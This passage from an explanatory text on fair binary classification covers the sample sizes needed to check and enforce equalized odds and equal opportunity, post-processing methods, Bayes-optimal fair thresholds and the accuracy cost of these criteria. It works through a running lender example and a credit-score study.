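In the lender's data, min P is 0.005. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2.07 million records, including about 10,300 of group B's positives. That many records are sufficient, but the bound is loose. With true positive rates near 0.7, a normal approximation suggests that about 320 positives from group B, or 65,000 records in total, would be enough.

The lender's 10,000 records are too few by either calculation. The test would flag a perfectly fair classifier about 45% of the time, and it would clear one with true positive rates of 0.7 in group A and 0.6 in group B more than a fifth of the time.

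### Why training needs more data than checking

These calculations assume that someone chose the classifier before seeing the records. But training searches a family of classifiers for an accurate one that satisfies the constraint on the sample, and a large family may contain many that satisfy it only by luck. Woodworth and colleagues measure the size of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of points its members can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with an intercept, this is one more than the number of features.

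If the learner minimises training error subject to a limit on the sample gaps, the upper bound on the true gaps grows with the VC dimension. This dependence on complexity is not just a weakness of the proof, because in one constructed example, at least half the time, the true gap exceeds a quantity that grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers. But with n training examples, the gap in that example shrinks like 1/n, while the upper bound shrinks only like 1/√n, so the two results leave open how severe the problem is.

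Their solution has two steps, each of which uses half of the records:

1. Train the most accurate classifier whose gaps on the first half are below a chosen limit.
2. For each combination of prediction and group, choose a probability of predicting 1. Choose these four probabilities to minimise error on the second half while keeping the gaps there small.

The second step removes the dependence on model complexity because it chooses only four numbers, whatever the model. Suppose the trained classifier has a true positive rate of t in some group. The correction predicts 1 with probability p₁ for people whom the classifier accepted and p₀ for people whom it rejected, so the new true positive rate is p₁t + p₀(1 − t). Every correction depends on the same t, so once the second half provides good estimates of two rates in each group, it provides good estimates for all corrections.

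Suppose the estimated true positive rates are 0.8 in group A and 0.7 in group B. Accepting a third of the rejected people in group B raises its estimated rate to 0.8. If the classifier's true rate in group B is 0.76, the corrected rate is 0.84, so an error of 0.06 in the estimate leads to a gap of 0.04 between the groups.

With high probability, the final classifier satisfies

excess error ≤ C₁ √((VC + log(1/δ)) / (n min P))

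largest gap ≤ C₂ √(log(1/δ) / (n min P))

where C₁ and C₂ are constants, VC is the VC dimension, and the excess is relative to the best classifier in the family that satisfies equalized odds exactly. The second line does not contain the VC dimension. Up to constants, learning a nearly fair classifier therefore takes no more records than detecting an unfair one.

Complexity still affects accuracy. If the first step leaves a gap of α, the best correction can add up to α to the error rate, so the first step also needs a constraint, and the smallest cell appears in both lines. The first step is computationally hard for most families of classifiers, and the second requires the protected attribute at prediction time. Splitting the lender's data would also leave about 25 of group B's positives in each half, raising the standard error of the group's true positive rate to 0.092.

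### Slack and safety margins

The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues uses the same records to train the model and to enforce the constraint. For most families of classifiers, their bound on excess classification error shrinks as 1/√n. Their bound on the violation of demographic parity shrinks as one over the square root of the group's size, and their bound for equalized odds as one over the square root of the cell's size. For group B in the lender's data, these three factors are 0.01, 0.032 and 0.14. Each multiplies a constant that grows with the complexity of the family, so with this method a more complex family has a weaker fairness guarantee.

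The theory also sets how much slack to allow in the constraints, but for a cell of 50 examples this slack is too large to be useful. With δ = 0.05, the equal opportunity constraint would have to let group B's true positive rate differ from the overall rate by up to 0.57, even if the complexity term were zero. Agarwal and colleagues instead used slacks between 0.001 and 0.1 in their experiments.

Slack makes a constraint easier to satisfy on the sample, but anyone who needs it to hold in the population must tighten it. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) proves that a constraint enforced on a large sample holds in the population only about half the time. This is because, when a constraint limits accuracy, training pushes the model to the limit, and sampling error is equally likely to put the true value on either side.

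A margin of 1.645 standard errors raises the probability to 95%. Suppose the lender wants group B's true positive rate to be at most 0.1 below group A's. With a standard error of 0.066, the margin is 0.108, so group B's sample rate would have to be slightly higher than group A's. With ten times as many records of every kind, the margin would be 0.034, and group B's sample rate could be up to 0.066 below group A's.

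Xue and colleagues get the same effect without estimating the standard error, by requiring the constraint to hold under every sufficiently small reweighting of the training data. Their guarantee applies to large samples and smooth constraints, so it is only approximate for a cell of 50 examples, or for rates that jump whenever a prediction changes.

### A separate data set for the constraint

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, extend data splitting to many other constraints. They fit the model's parameters on one data set and set the constraints' multipliers on another, much as one usually tunes a model's settings on validation data. Their bound on how much the violation can differ between the second data set and the population depends on the number of constraints but not on the model's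 complexity.

Cotter and colleagues ran one of their tests on the COMPAS data, where a positive prediction is that the defendant will reoffend. The constraint allowed the true positive rate in each of four overlapping groups (Black, white, female and male defendants) to exceed the overall rate by at most five percentage points. They chose a neural network with 50 hidden units because it overfits. The table gives averages over 100 runs, and the violation is the amount beyond the permitted five points.

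| Training method | Test error | Largest violation on test data |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.353 | 0.046 |
| Constraint on the same data | 0.353 | 0.038 |
| Constraint on separate data | 0.378 | 0.004 |

Without any constraint, the overfitted network's largest violation on the training data was only 0.004, so enforcing the constraint on the same data changed little. Using separate data to enforce it exposed the violation but raised the error rate by 2.5 percentage points, probably in part because the network had half as many records to learn from. Cotter and colleagues used a simplified algorithm that their theorems do not cover.

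In the simulations, using a separate data set for the constraint helped the largest networks most and linear models least. Separate data prevents the model from overfitting the constraint, but it does not reduce ordinary sampling error. A lender with a simple model might gain little from splitting a cell of 50 examples.

### Collecting more records

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the dependence on the smallest cell is unavoidable for their definition of approximate fairness, and that it gives developers a reason to collect more data and labels for minority groups. The number of records they need depends heavily on how they sample. To halve the standard error of group B's true positive rate, the lender needs 200 positives instead of 50. Finding the other 150 would take about 30,000 more records if the lender samples from all applicants, but only about 3,000 if it samples from group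 B.

A group's true positive rate is calculated only from that group's positive examples, so sampling more heavily from one group, or from one label within a group, does not bias it as long as selection within each combination of group and label is random. The overall error rate would need weights to restore the original proportions, and so would the selection rate if the lender sampled by label.

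### Records without labels

Records without labels can also help, although a true positive rate seems to require them. Let η(x, a) be the probability that someone with features x in group a has Y = 1. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, use the identity

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = E[η(X, a) Ŷ | A = a] / E[η(X, a) | A = a]

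The numerator is the share of the group who are positive and accepted by the classifier, and the denominator is the share who are positive. If η is known, we can compute both averages without any labels. For example, if four people have probabilities of being positive of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the classifier accepts the first two, the estimated true positive rate is (0.9 + 0.6)/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.75. In the lender's data, all 1,000 members of group B would contribute to the estimate, along with any number of unlabelled applicants.

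The method first estimates η from labelled data, then uses unlabelled data to choose a threshold on η for each group. Under mild conditions, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity has thresholds of 1/(2 − θ/P_A) in group A and 1/(2 + θ/P_B) in group B, where P_A and P_B are the shares of the whole population made up of positives from group A and from group B. The method therefore only has to search for the θ that makes the estimated gap smallest. In the lender's data, P_A = 0.18 and P_B = 0.005. If θ = 0.0025, group B's threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while group A's rises only to 0.503.

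The method still needs labels to learn η. If the estimates for the last two people in the example were 0.1 each instead of 0.3 and 0.2, the estimated true positive rate would be 0.88. More unlabelled data would not correct this if the estimates of η kept the same error. With only 50 positives in group B, the estimates for that group may depend heavily on patterns from group A. Chzhen and colleagues prove that as both data sets grow, the gap tends to zero and accuracy approaches the best possible, provided the estimates of η converge to the truth. They give no rate of convergence because it depends on how quickly those estimates improve.

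One of the paper's experiments kept labels for a tenth of the COMPAS and Adult data and varied the amount of unlabelled data. The paper reports that accuracy rose and the gap in true positive rates shrank as the amount of unlabelled data grew. With eight tenths of the data unlabelled, the gap was 0.05 on COMPAS and 0.04 on Adult. The main benchmark results don't test the benefit of extra data, because they used the same labelled records for both steps.

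### Noisy and private group data

A developer can assign a record to a cell only if they know the person's group as well as their label. Laws often restrict the collection of group data, and people may be unwilling to provide it. One way to protect them is randomised response, in which each person sometimes reports the wrong group at random, so that no one who holds the data can be certain of anyone's group. With two groups and a privacy parameter ε of 1 (smaller values give more privacy), people report their true group with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73.

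This can hide a large gap. In the lender's data, about 37 of group B's 50 positives would report being in group B, but so would about 484 of group A's 1,800. If the true positive rates are 0.8 in group A and 0.7 in group B, the rates by reported group are about 0.799 and 0.793, so a gap of 0.1 would appear as 0.006.

Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) prove in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* that a classifier that does not use the reported group satisfies exact equality between reported groups if and only if it satisfies exact equality between true groups. This equivalence no longer holds when any gap is allowed, as the example shows. Since the probabilities of misreporting are known, Mozannar and colleagues can reverse the mixing of groups to estimate the true gap.

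In the example, the correction multiplies both the apparent gap and its sampling error by about 17. The standard error of the corrected gap is about 0.35, compared with about 0.066 if the lender knew everyone's group. By a normal approximation, the lender would need about 460,000 records to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The bound of Mozannar and colleagues, which grows with 1/(min P)², gives more than 40 trillion, which is too large to be useful for planning a sample.

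If some people decline to state their group, the developer can fit the model on every record and enforce the constraint on only the records with a known group. Mozannar and colleagues show that the excess classification error then depends on the total number of records, but the fairness violation depends on how many people in the smallest cell stated their group. If a random half of group B's positives stated their group, the lender would have 25 records and an unbiased estimate of their true positive rate. The estimate could be biased if people with high incomes were more willing to answer, because income also affects the prediction.

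Faulty group labels could also make post-processing harmful. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, study the case in which the developer has noisy group labels when choosing the correction but knows the true group when making predictions. Leaving sampling error aside, they prove that the correction increases neither gap under two conditions:

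- Among people with the same true group and label, errors in the recorded group are independent of the original classifier's prediction.
- For each label, the two groups' rates of misrecording are both below 1 and add up to at most 1.

If either condition fails, the correction can make a gap larger. Inferring race from features that also affect the prediction could violate the independence condition. Randomised response with ε = 1 meets both conditions, since the misreporting rates add up to 0.54. Meeting them guarantees that the correction won't make a gap larger, but it may still shrink the gap only slightly. For example, a correction based on an apparent gap of 0.006 would leave most of a true gap of 0.1 in place.

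A trained model can also leak information about the people in its training data. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RaCO-DP, an algorithm that protects the whole record, not only the group. At each training step, RaCO-DP takes a random batch of records, sums the predictions in each cell and adds random noise to the totals. It uses the noisy totals to update both the model and the multipliers. Each person belongs to exactly one cell, so one set of noisy totals is enough for all the constraints.

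The noise has the same spread in every cell, so it distorts the smallest cells most. A batch of 1,000 of the lender's records would contain about five positives from group B and 180 from group A. A noise standard deviation of 1.4 is 28% of the smaller count and less than 1% of the larger.

The smallest cell also appears in their convergence theorem, which bounds how far the algorithm ends from a point where small changes to the model no longer improve the objective. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound has two terms, one inversely proportional to the cube root of n and the other to the fourth root, where n is the number of records in the smallest group for demographic parity or the smallest cell for equalized odds. Moving from demographic parity to equalized odds would reduce the lender's n from 1,000 to 50 and make the two terms about 2.7 and 2.1 times as large. The theorem concerns optimisation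 and does not show how well the constraint would hold for new applicants.

In experiments that included equalized odds on credit card data, RaCO-DP was more accurate than earlier private methods at the same level of disparity. With logistic regression, it sometimes nearly matched training without privacy. Yaghini and colleagues attribute this to fast convergence and to samples that were large relative to the number of model parameters. But a large sample can still contain a very small cell, as the lender's does.

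## The case that the criteria go together with accuracy

Hardt, Price and Srebro argued that equalized odds and equal opportunity serve the usual aim of machine learning, accurate prediction. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria, and better prediction makes them easier to meet. While prediction is still poor, the criteria place most of the resulting loss on the decision maker, who can invest in better data.

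### Perfect and nearly perfect predictors

The argument also applies to nearly perfect predictors, which matters because no one has a perfect predictor of loan default. Suppose a classifier is wrong about at most 5% of the people in every cell. A developer who knows everyone's group can change some predictions at random to raise the error rate in each cell to exactly 5%. The classifier then satisfies equalized odds and is still wrong about only 5% of people.

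The same reasoning works for any error rate ε below 1/2, so the accuracy lost by imposing the constraint goes to zero as ε does. Under demographic parity, some loss can remain, because that constraint can rule out even a perfect predictor.

### Better information about the worst-predicted group

Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, study what happens between these extremes. They start from a calibrated score, meaning that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have Y = 1. A refinement is another calibrated score that keeps all the information in the original and may add more. For example, it might split the people with a score of 0.5 into two equal groups, one with a score of 0.8 and the other with 0.2. They prove that if the share of people selected stays fixed, a refinement never lowers the true positive rate or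 raises the false positive rate.

One of their examples has a score that predicts everyone in group A perfectly and gives everyone in group B 0.5. Suppose each group has 100 people, half of whom would repay a loan. Without a fairness constraint, the lowest possible error rate is 25%, because all the mistakes are in group B. Any rule for group B accepts repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so equalized odds requires the lender to do the same in group A, and the error rate rises to 50%.

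Now suppose the lender finds a feature that splits group B into 50 people with a score of 0.8 and 50 with 0.2. Accepting the people with 0.8 gives a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. The lowest error rate is now 10% without the constraint and 20% with it, so equalized odds raises the error rate by 10 percentage points instead of 25.

Better predictions do not always reduce the accuracy lost to equalized odds. If everyone in both groups had a score of 0.5, the error rate would be 50% with or without the constraint. If predictions then became perfect for group A alone, the error rate would fall to 25% without the constraint but stay at 50% with it. The best fair rule would be no worse than before, as the theorem implies, but equalized odds would now add 25 percentage points to the error rate. Narrowing that gap requires better predictions for the poorly predicted group,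 which may not be possible. Garg, Kim and Reingold point out that it is hard to tell whether a group is inherently less predictable or whether the developers lost information about it.

### Who pays for poor prediction

In the original version of this example, a lender who requires a 70% chance of repayment refuses everyone in group B, including the 50 people who would repay. Under equal opportunity, a lender who still wants to accept all of group A's repayers must accept everyone in group B. The lender still makes 50 mistakes, but they are now defaults that the lender has to cover instead of refusals of people who would repay. Hardt and colleagues call this a transfer of the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker. They consider it reasonable because the lender, unlike an applicant, can pay for better data.

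The incentive can be large even if the group is small. Suppose there are 9,900 applicants in group A and 100 in group B. Without a constraint, the new feature would prevent 30 mistakes, all in group B. Under equalized odds it would prevent 3,000, because the lender would no longer have to ignore most of what it knows about group A.

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of a firm that sets a threshold for each group to maximise its expected utility. Without a constraint, errors in group B's data do not affect decisions about group A, so the firm has little reason to correct them if group B is small. A fairness constraint links the two thresholds, and correcting the data then benefits both groups.

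A decision maker could also collect better data without being under a fairness constraint. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) recommends this as an alternative because it can raise the decision maker's returns and lead it to admit more applicants from disadvantaged groups. But the example suggests why a lender might not do this voluntarily. A new data source may be worth buying to avoid 3,000 mistakes but not to avoid 30.

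The constraint can also harm borrowers. Until the lender finds the new feature, equalized odds makes it accept repayers and defaulters at the same rate in both groups. Only half of the applicants it accepted would repay, which is below its 70% requirement, so its best choice is to refuse everyone. The 4,950 people in group A who would have repaid then lose their loans. Both versions of the incentive argument also describe how a profit-seeking firm should respond to a constraint, not how any actual firm has responded.

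### Post-processing yes-or-no predictions

Hardt and colleagues' method has the same form as the second step of Woodworth and colleagues' procedure, with one probability of acceptance for each combination of group and original prediction. Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and that 600 people in group A and 300 in group B have Y = 1. The classifier has a false positive rate of 0.3 and a true positive rate of 0.9 in group A, and 0.1 and 0.55 in group B. It makes 180 mistakes in group A and 205 in group B, or 385 in total. The method then works as follows:

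1. Plot each group as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. Group A is at (0.3, 0.9) and group B is at (0.1, 0.55).
2. Find the points that each group can reach. In group A, rejecting everyone gives (0, 0), accepting everyone gives (1, 1), and reversing every prediction gives (0.7, 0.1). Random mixtures of these rules and the original one reach every point in the quadrilateral with these four corners, and no others. Group B's quadrilateral has corners at (0, 0), (0.1, 0.55), (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.45).
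3. Find where the two regions overlap, because equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. The upper edge of the overlap runs from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.6) and then to (1, 1).
4. Choose the point in the overlap with the fewest mistakes. At false positive rate f and true positive rate t, the expected number is 900(1 − t) + 1,100f. This is 900 at (0, 0), 580 at (0.2, 0.6) and 1,100 at (1, 1), so the best point is (0.2, 0.6).
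5. Move both groups there. In group A, keep two thirds of the acceptances, chosen at random, and all the rejections. In group B, keep all the acceptances and accept a ninth of the people whom the classifier rejected.

A computer can find the same answer by solving a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. Let a₁ be the probability of accepting someone in group A whom the classifier accepted, and a₀ the probability of accepting someone in group A whom it rejected. Define b₁ and b₀ in the same way for group B. The program is

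minimise 900 − 420a₁ + 220a₀ − 95b₁ + 495b₀

subject to

0.9a₁ + 0.1a₀ = 0.55b₁ + 0.45b₀ (equal true positive rates)

0.3a₁ + 0.7a₀ = 0.1b₁ + 0.9b₀ (equal false positive rates)

with all four probabilities between 0 and 1. For equal opportunity, the developer drops the equation for false positive rates. The best solution then has 548 mistakes instead of 580.

The coefficients depend only on how many people in each cell the classifier accepted, so the developer doesn't need individual records. Hardt and colleagues note that adding noise to these counts could protect privacy. Once the four probabilities are fixed, the developer needs only a new applicant's original prediction and group to apply them.

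The rule selected depends on the objective as well as the constraints. IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), an implementation of the method, minimises the false positive rate minus the true positive rate, summed over the two groups, rather than the number of mistakes. This gives all four cells equal weight whatever their size. It leads to the same solution in the example above, but not for the earlier lender with 60 orange and 40 blue applicants. For that lender, the rule that satisfies equalized odds with the fewest mistakes accepts everyone and makes 40. IBM's objective instead selects a rule with a false positive rate of 0.25 and a true positive rate of about 0.44, which makes an average of 43.75 mistakes but still distinguishes repayers from defaulters.

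### Post-processing scores

A score contains more information than a yes-or-no prediction, so post-processing the score can give better results. Suppose the predictions for the 2,000 people came from a score with three levels:

| Score | Group A, Y = 1 | Group A, Y = 0 | Group B, Y = 1 | Group B, Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 360 | 40 | 165 | 70 |
| Medium | 180 | 80 | 75 | 140 |
| Low | 60 | 280 | 60 | 490 |

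The original classifier accepted people with a medium score in group A, where 69% of them have Y = 1, but not in group B, where only 35% do.

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Group A's curve passes through (0.1, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9), and group B's passes through (0.1, 0.55) and (0.3, 0.8). With randomisation, a classifier can achieve any point between a group's curve and the diagonal, but none above the curve. Since group B's curve is lower throughout, equalized odds limits both groups to points on or below group B's curve.

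The best of these points is (0.3, 0.8), with 510 mistakes. In group B, the lender reaches it by accepting everyone with a high or medium score. Group A could have a true positive rate of 0.9 at the same false positive rate, so the lender has to make its predictions for group A worse. It can do this by accepting everyone with a high score, 63% of those with a medium score and 11% of those with a low score. When the groups' ROC curves cross, the limiting group depends on the false positive rate, and the best curve for equalized odds is the lowest of the groups' curves at each rate.

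For a continuous score, the randomised rule needs at most two thresholds in each group. The lender accepts everyone above the higher threshold, rejects everyone below the lower one, and accepts people in between with a fixed probability.

Equal opportunity allows each group to stay on its own ROC curve, because only the true positive rates have to match. If the curves are continuous, one fixed threshold per group is enough, without randomisation. With only three score levels, the lender has to divide the medium level in group A, accepting everyone with a high score and two thirds of those with a medium score. In group B, it accepts everyone with a high or medium score. Both true positive rates are then 0.8, and the rule makes 483 mistakes.

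| Rule | Group A: false, true positive rate | Group B: false, true positive rate | Mistakes among 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.55 | 385 |
| Equal opportunity, from scores | 0.23, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.80 | 483 |
| Equalized odds, from scores | 0.30, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.80 | 510 |
| Equal opportunity, from yes-or-no predictions | 0.18, 0.55 | 0.10, 0.55 | 548 |
| Equalized odds, from yes-or-no predictions | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.60 | 580 |

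*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) applies the same geometry to more criteria. Its method chooses a reachable pair of rates for each group and limits the gap between groups in any measure that is a ratio of two linear functions of those rates. It can therefore handle predictive parity, which does not fit the reductions framework of Agarwal and colleagues.

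### Why the score and the group are enough

Post-processing uses only a person's score and group. Hardt and colleagues prove that it loses no accuracy compared with training a fair classifier on all the features if the score is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it equals the true probability of Y = 1 given the person's features and group. The most accurate classifier under either equalized odds or equal opportunity is then a function of the score and the group, with some randomisation where necessary.

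The proof starts with any fair classifier that uses all the features. It then gives each applicant the prediction that classifier would have made for someone chosen at random from the same group with the same probability of repaying. Because the two people have the same chance of repaying, this swap doesn't change either error rate in any group. The new rule uses only the applicant's score and group, so post-processing could have produced it.

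Real scores are only estimates of these probabilities. To measure how far an estimated score is from the Bayes-optimal one, Hardt and colleagues compare the shares of people above each threshold under the two scores, separately in each cell. The largest difference over all cells and thresholds is d_K, the conditional Kolmogorov distance. If the loss for each prediction is between 0 and 1, the best equalized odds predictor derived from the estimated score satisfies

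expected loss ≤ lowest possible expected loss under equalized odds + 2√2 d_K

and the same bound holds for equal opportunity. If d_K = 0.02, the added loss is at most about 0.057. For the ordinary error rate, the proof gives a slightly better bound of 2d_K, or 0.04, because the weights on the two kinds of error add up to 1.

Because d_K is a maximum over cells, a poor score in even the smallest cell makes the bound weak. Woodworth and colleagues constructed examples in which the score is far from Bayes-optimal and post-processing does much worse than a constraint imposed during training. The bound also compares the result with the best fair predictor, not the original classifier, so the loss from adding the constraint could still be large. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise developers to use post-processing only when they can't improve the features or collect more data.

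### Exact thresholds for the best fair classifier

Later work replaced the geometric search with formulas. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives them from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms.

For equal opportunity, the result is the pair of thresholds that Chzhen, Denis and colleagues used in their method for unlabelled data. The reasoning is similar to putting a price on the gap between the groups. Suppose group A has the higher true positive rate, and let η be the probability that a particular applicant has Y = 1. Accepting the applicant instead of rejecting them reduces the expected number of mistakes by 2η − 1. If the applicant is in group A, it also widens the gap in proportion to η/P_A, where P_A is the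 share of the population made up of group A's positives. At a price of θ, accepting them is worthwhile if

2η − 1 > θη/P_A, or equivalently η > 1/(2 − θ/P_A)

In group B, accepting someone narrows the gap, so the sign changes and the threshold is 1/(2 + θ/P_B).

In the example with 2,000 people, P_A = 0.3, P_B = 0.15 and the right value of θ is 1/6. This gives thresholds of 0.69 in group A and 0.32 in group B. Medium-score applicants in group B have a 0.35 probability of repaying, so the lender accepts them. Medium-score applicants in group A are exactly at the threshold, which is why the lender could accept some and reject others.

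Zeng and colleagues also prove that the lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of the permitted gap, so each further reduction of the same size adds at least as many mistakes as the one before. In the example, the original gap in true positive rates is 0.35. Reducing it to 0.10 adds 65 mistakes, or 2.6 per percentage point. Reducing it from 0.10 to zero adds another 33, or 3.3 per point.

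A developer can obtain the same classifier by changing the training data instead of the predictions. If a group's fair threshold is H, Zeng and colleagues multiply the number of its positives by 1 − H and the number of its negatives by H, up to a constant for each group. In group B, each positive then counts as about 0.68 and each negative as about 0.32. Among people with a medium score, the weighted share of positives rises from 35% to 53%, so an ordinary classifier with a threshold of 1/2 would accept them. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, resampling, weighted training and post-processing therefore all produce the same classifier.

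Equalized odds needs a second price, φ, for the gap in false positive rates. If N_A and N_B are the shares of the population made up of each group's negatives, the thresholds are

group A: (1 + φ/N_A) / (2 + φ/N_A − θ/P_A)

group B: (1 − φ/N_B) / (2 − φ/N_B + θ/P_B)

Fixed thresholds of this form can be optimal only if suitable points on the two groups' ROC curves are close enough together. Zeng and colleagues' theorem, under which they are optimal whenever the permitted gap is above zero, therefore can't be true in every case. Suppose two groups are the same size, half of each group has Y = 1, and the scores of the positives and negatives in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average scores of positives and negatives differ by 3 in group A and by 1 in group B. If the rates may differ by up to 0.05, two fixed thresholds can meet the limit only near the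 ends of the ROC curves, where the lender accepts or rejects most people. The lowest error rate is then about 37%. Using randomised predictions in group A, as Hardt and colleagues do, lowers it to about 28%.

Group thresholds also require the lender to know each applicant's group. *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2023) derives a rule that doesn't. The rule starts from the most accurate unconstrained classifier and reverses some of its predictions, chosen by a bias score. A prediction's score is the change in the gap between groups from reversing it, divided by the expected loss of accuracy.

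Suppose the classifier is 60% sure of one prediction and 90% sure of another. Reversing the first would lower the expected number of correct predictions by 0.2, and reversing the second would lower it by 0.8. If both reversals would narrow the gap by the same amount, the first prediction has four times the bias score of the second. For equal opportunity, the best rule reverses every prediction whose bias score is above a cut-off. When the features reveal the group, this rule is equivalent to the group thresholds above.

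For equalized odds, each prediction has two bias scores, one for each label, and the rule reverses the prediction if a weighted sum of them exceeds 1. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues found that the rule reversed some predictions when the permitted gap was 0.15 but not when it was 0.01. No single ranking of predictions from most to least biased could produce this pattern. Their theorem assumes that the two bias scores have a joint continuous distribution. This assumption fails when the features reveal the group, because each score then determines the other among people with the same group and prediction. The theorem therefore does not cover the situation in which Hardt and colleagues needed randomisation.

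The formulas can also show how much accuracy any classifier must give up to reduce unfairness. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest possible error rate at each level of unfairness, using only each person's group and probability that Y = 1. The method uses some records to estimate the thresholds and the rest to estimate the error rate and the gap, and it adjusts the penalty for unfairness until the gap reaches the desired level. A developer can then see whether a fair classifier performs poorly because of its training method or because the data allow nothing better.

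The estimate depends on the quality of the probabilities. In one experiment on the Adult data, these came from a logistic regression, so a model with more informative probabilities might do better than the estimated limit. Sharma and colleagues also state that fairness constraints generally reduce accuracy. This is compatible with the argument from the perfect predictor, because the constraints stop reducing accuracy only when there is no uncertainty left.

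### More than two classes

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the exact form to any number of classes. The classifier adjusts the probability of each class using the weights on the fairness constraints, then predicts the class with the highest adjusted value. If several classes tie, it may have to choose between them at random. The theorem covers ties, so it does not require continuous scores. With two classes, the rule reduces to a threshold.

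Exact ties make the classifier hard to learn from data, so Zhang and colleagues also derive a smoothed version. It predicts class i with probability proportional to exp(β_i/τ), where β_i is the adjusted value of class i and τ controls the amount of smoothing. With τ = 0.01 and two leading classes at 0.50 and 0.48, the classifier picks the higher one about 88% of the time. Apart from estimation error, smoothing adds at most τ log m to the error rate for m classes, which is about 0.014 with four classes.

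One version of equal opportunity requires that, within each true class, the chance of a correct prediction be the same for every group. With two classes, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, which is equalized odds.

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, use similar smoothing in a post-processing method that can combine fairness with other requirements, such as a limit on how often the classifier declines to predict. As in the two-class case, randomisation turns the problem into a linear program. With more classes, equalized odds needs two constraints for each combination of group, true class and predicted class, or 200 for four groups and five classes. They prove limits on the error and the constraint violations for finite samples, but these limits depend on how well the developer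 has estimated the underlying probabilities.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003. They treated these as FICO scores, which US lenders commonly use. The data covered four racial groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. A person counted as a defaulter if they were at least 90 days late paying on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

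Lenders often required a score of 620 for loans at the best rates, and about 82% of people with that score did not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed that a loan breaks even when the borrower has an 82% chance of not defaulting. This makes lending to a defaulter about 4.6 times (82/18) as costly as refusing someone who would not default. They then calculated the most profitable rule under each constraint.

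| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Maximum profit, with a separate threshold for each group | 100% |
| Race-blind, with one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit, compared with 19.8% for equalized odds and 30.2% for demographic parity. The scores were most predictive for white people, and the lender could still benefit from this under equal opportunity. Under equalized odds, it had to predict everyone as poorly as the group with the least predictive scores. This also made lending more conservative, so people in every group who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan.

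The race-blind rule kept almost all the profit, but among people who would not default, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity removes this difference by using a different threshold for each group, which some critics consider unfair in itself.

These percentages are shares of profit, not accuracy. Because a loan to a defaulter counts 4.6 times as much as a wrong refusal, two rules with the same number of mistakes can yield very different profits. The figures come from a single US data set more than 20 years old, and they depend on which outcome is predicted. At a score of 620, the default rate was 18% for any account but about 2% for an individual new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose any-account default because it showed the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly. They also calculated the thresholds and the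 profits from the same score distributions, so the results do not include the losses a lender would face when applying estimated thresholds to new applicants.

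## The case that the criteria cost accuracy

A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria, but no lender, court or employer has one. When the features leave some doubt about Y, the most accurate classifier usually violates equal opportunity, and changing it to comply adds errors. The argument that nearly perfect predictors come close to satisfying the criteria depends on low error rates in every cell. A low overall error rate isn't enough, because a classifier that is right about 90% of people can still be wrong about everyone in the smallest cells.

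### Two imperfect features

Woodworth and colleagues constructed an example in which this happens. Half of the people have Y = 1. The protected attribute A, which is 0 or 1, matches Y for a share 1 − ε of them, and one other feature, X, matches Y for a share 1 − 2ε. Among people with the same label, X and A are independent. If ε = 0.1, A matches Y 90% of the time and X matches it 80% of the time, which gives these expected numbers among 1,000 people:

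| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 | Share with Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, X = 1 | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| A = 1, X = 0 | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| A = 0, X = 1 | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| A = 0, X = 0 | 10 | 360 | 3% |

The most accurate classifier accepts people in the rows where more than half have Y = 1. It therefore accepts everyone with A = 1, rejects everyone with A = 0 and ignores X. It makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 10%. But its true and false positive rates are both 1 for A = 1 and both 0 for A = 0, so the gaps between the groups are as large as possible.

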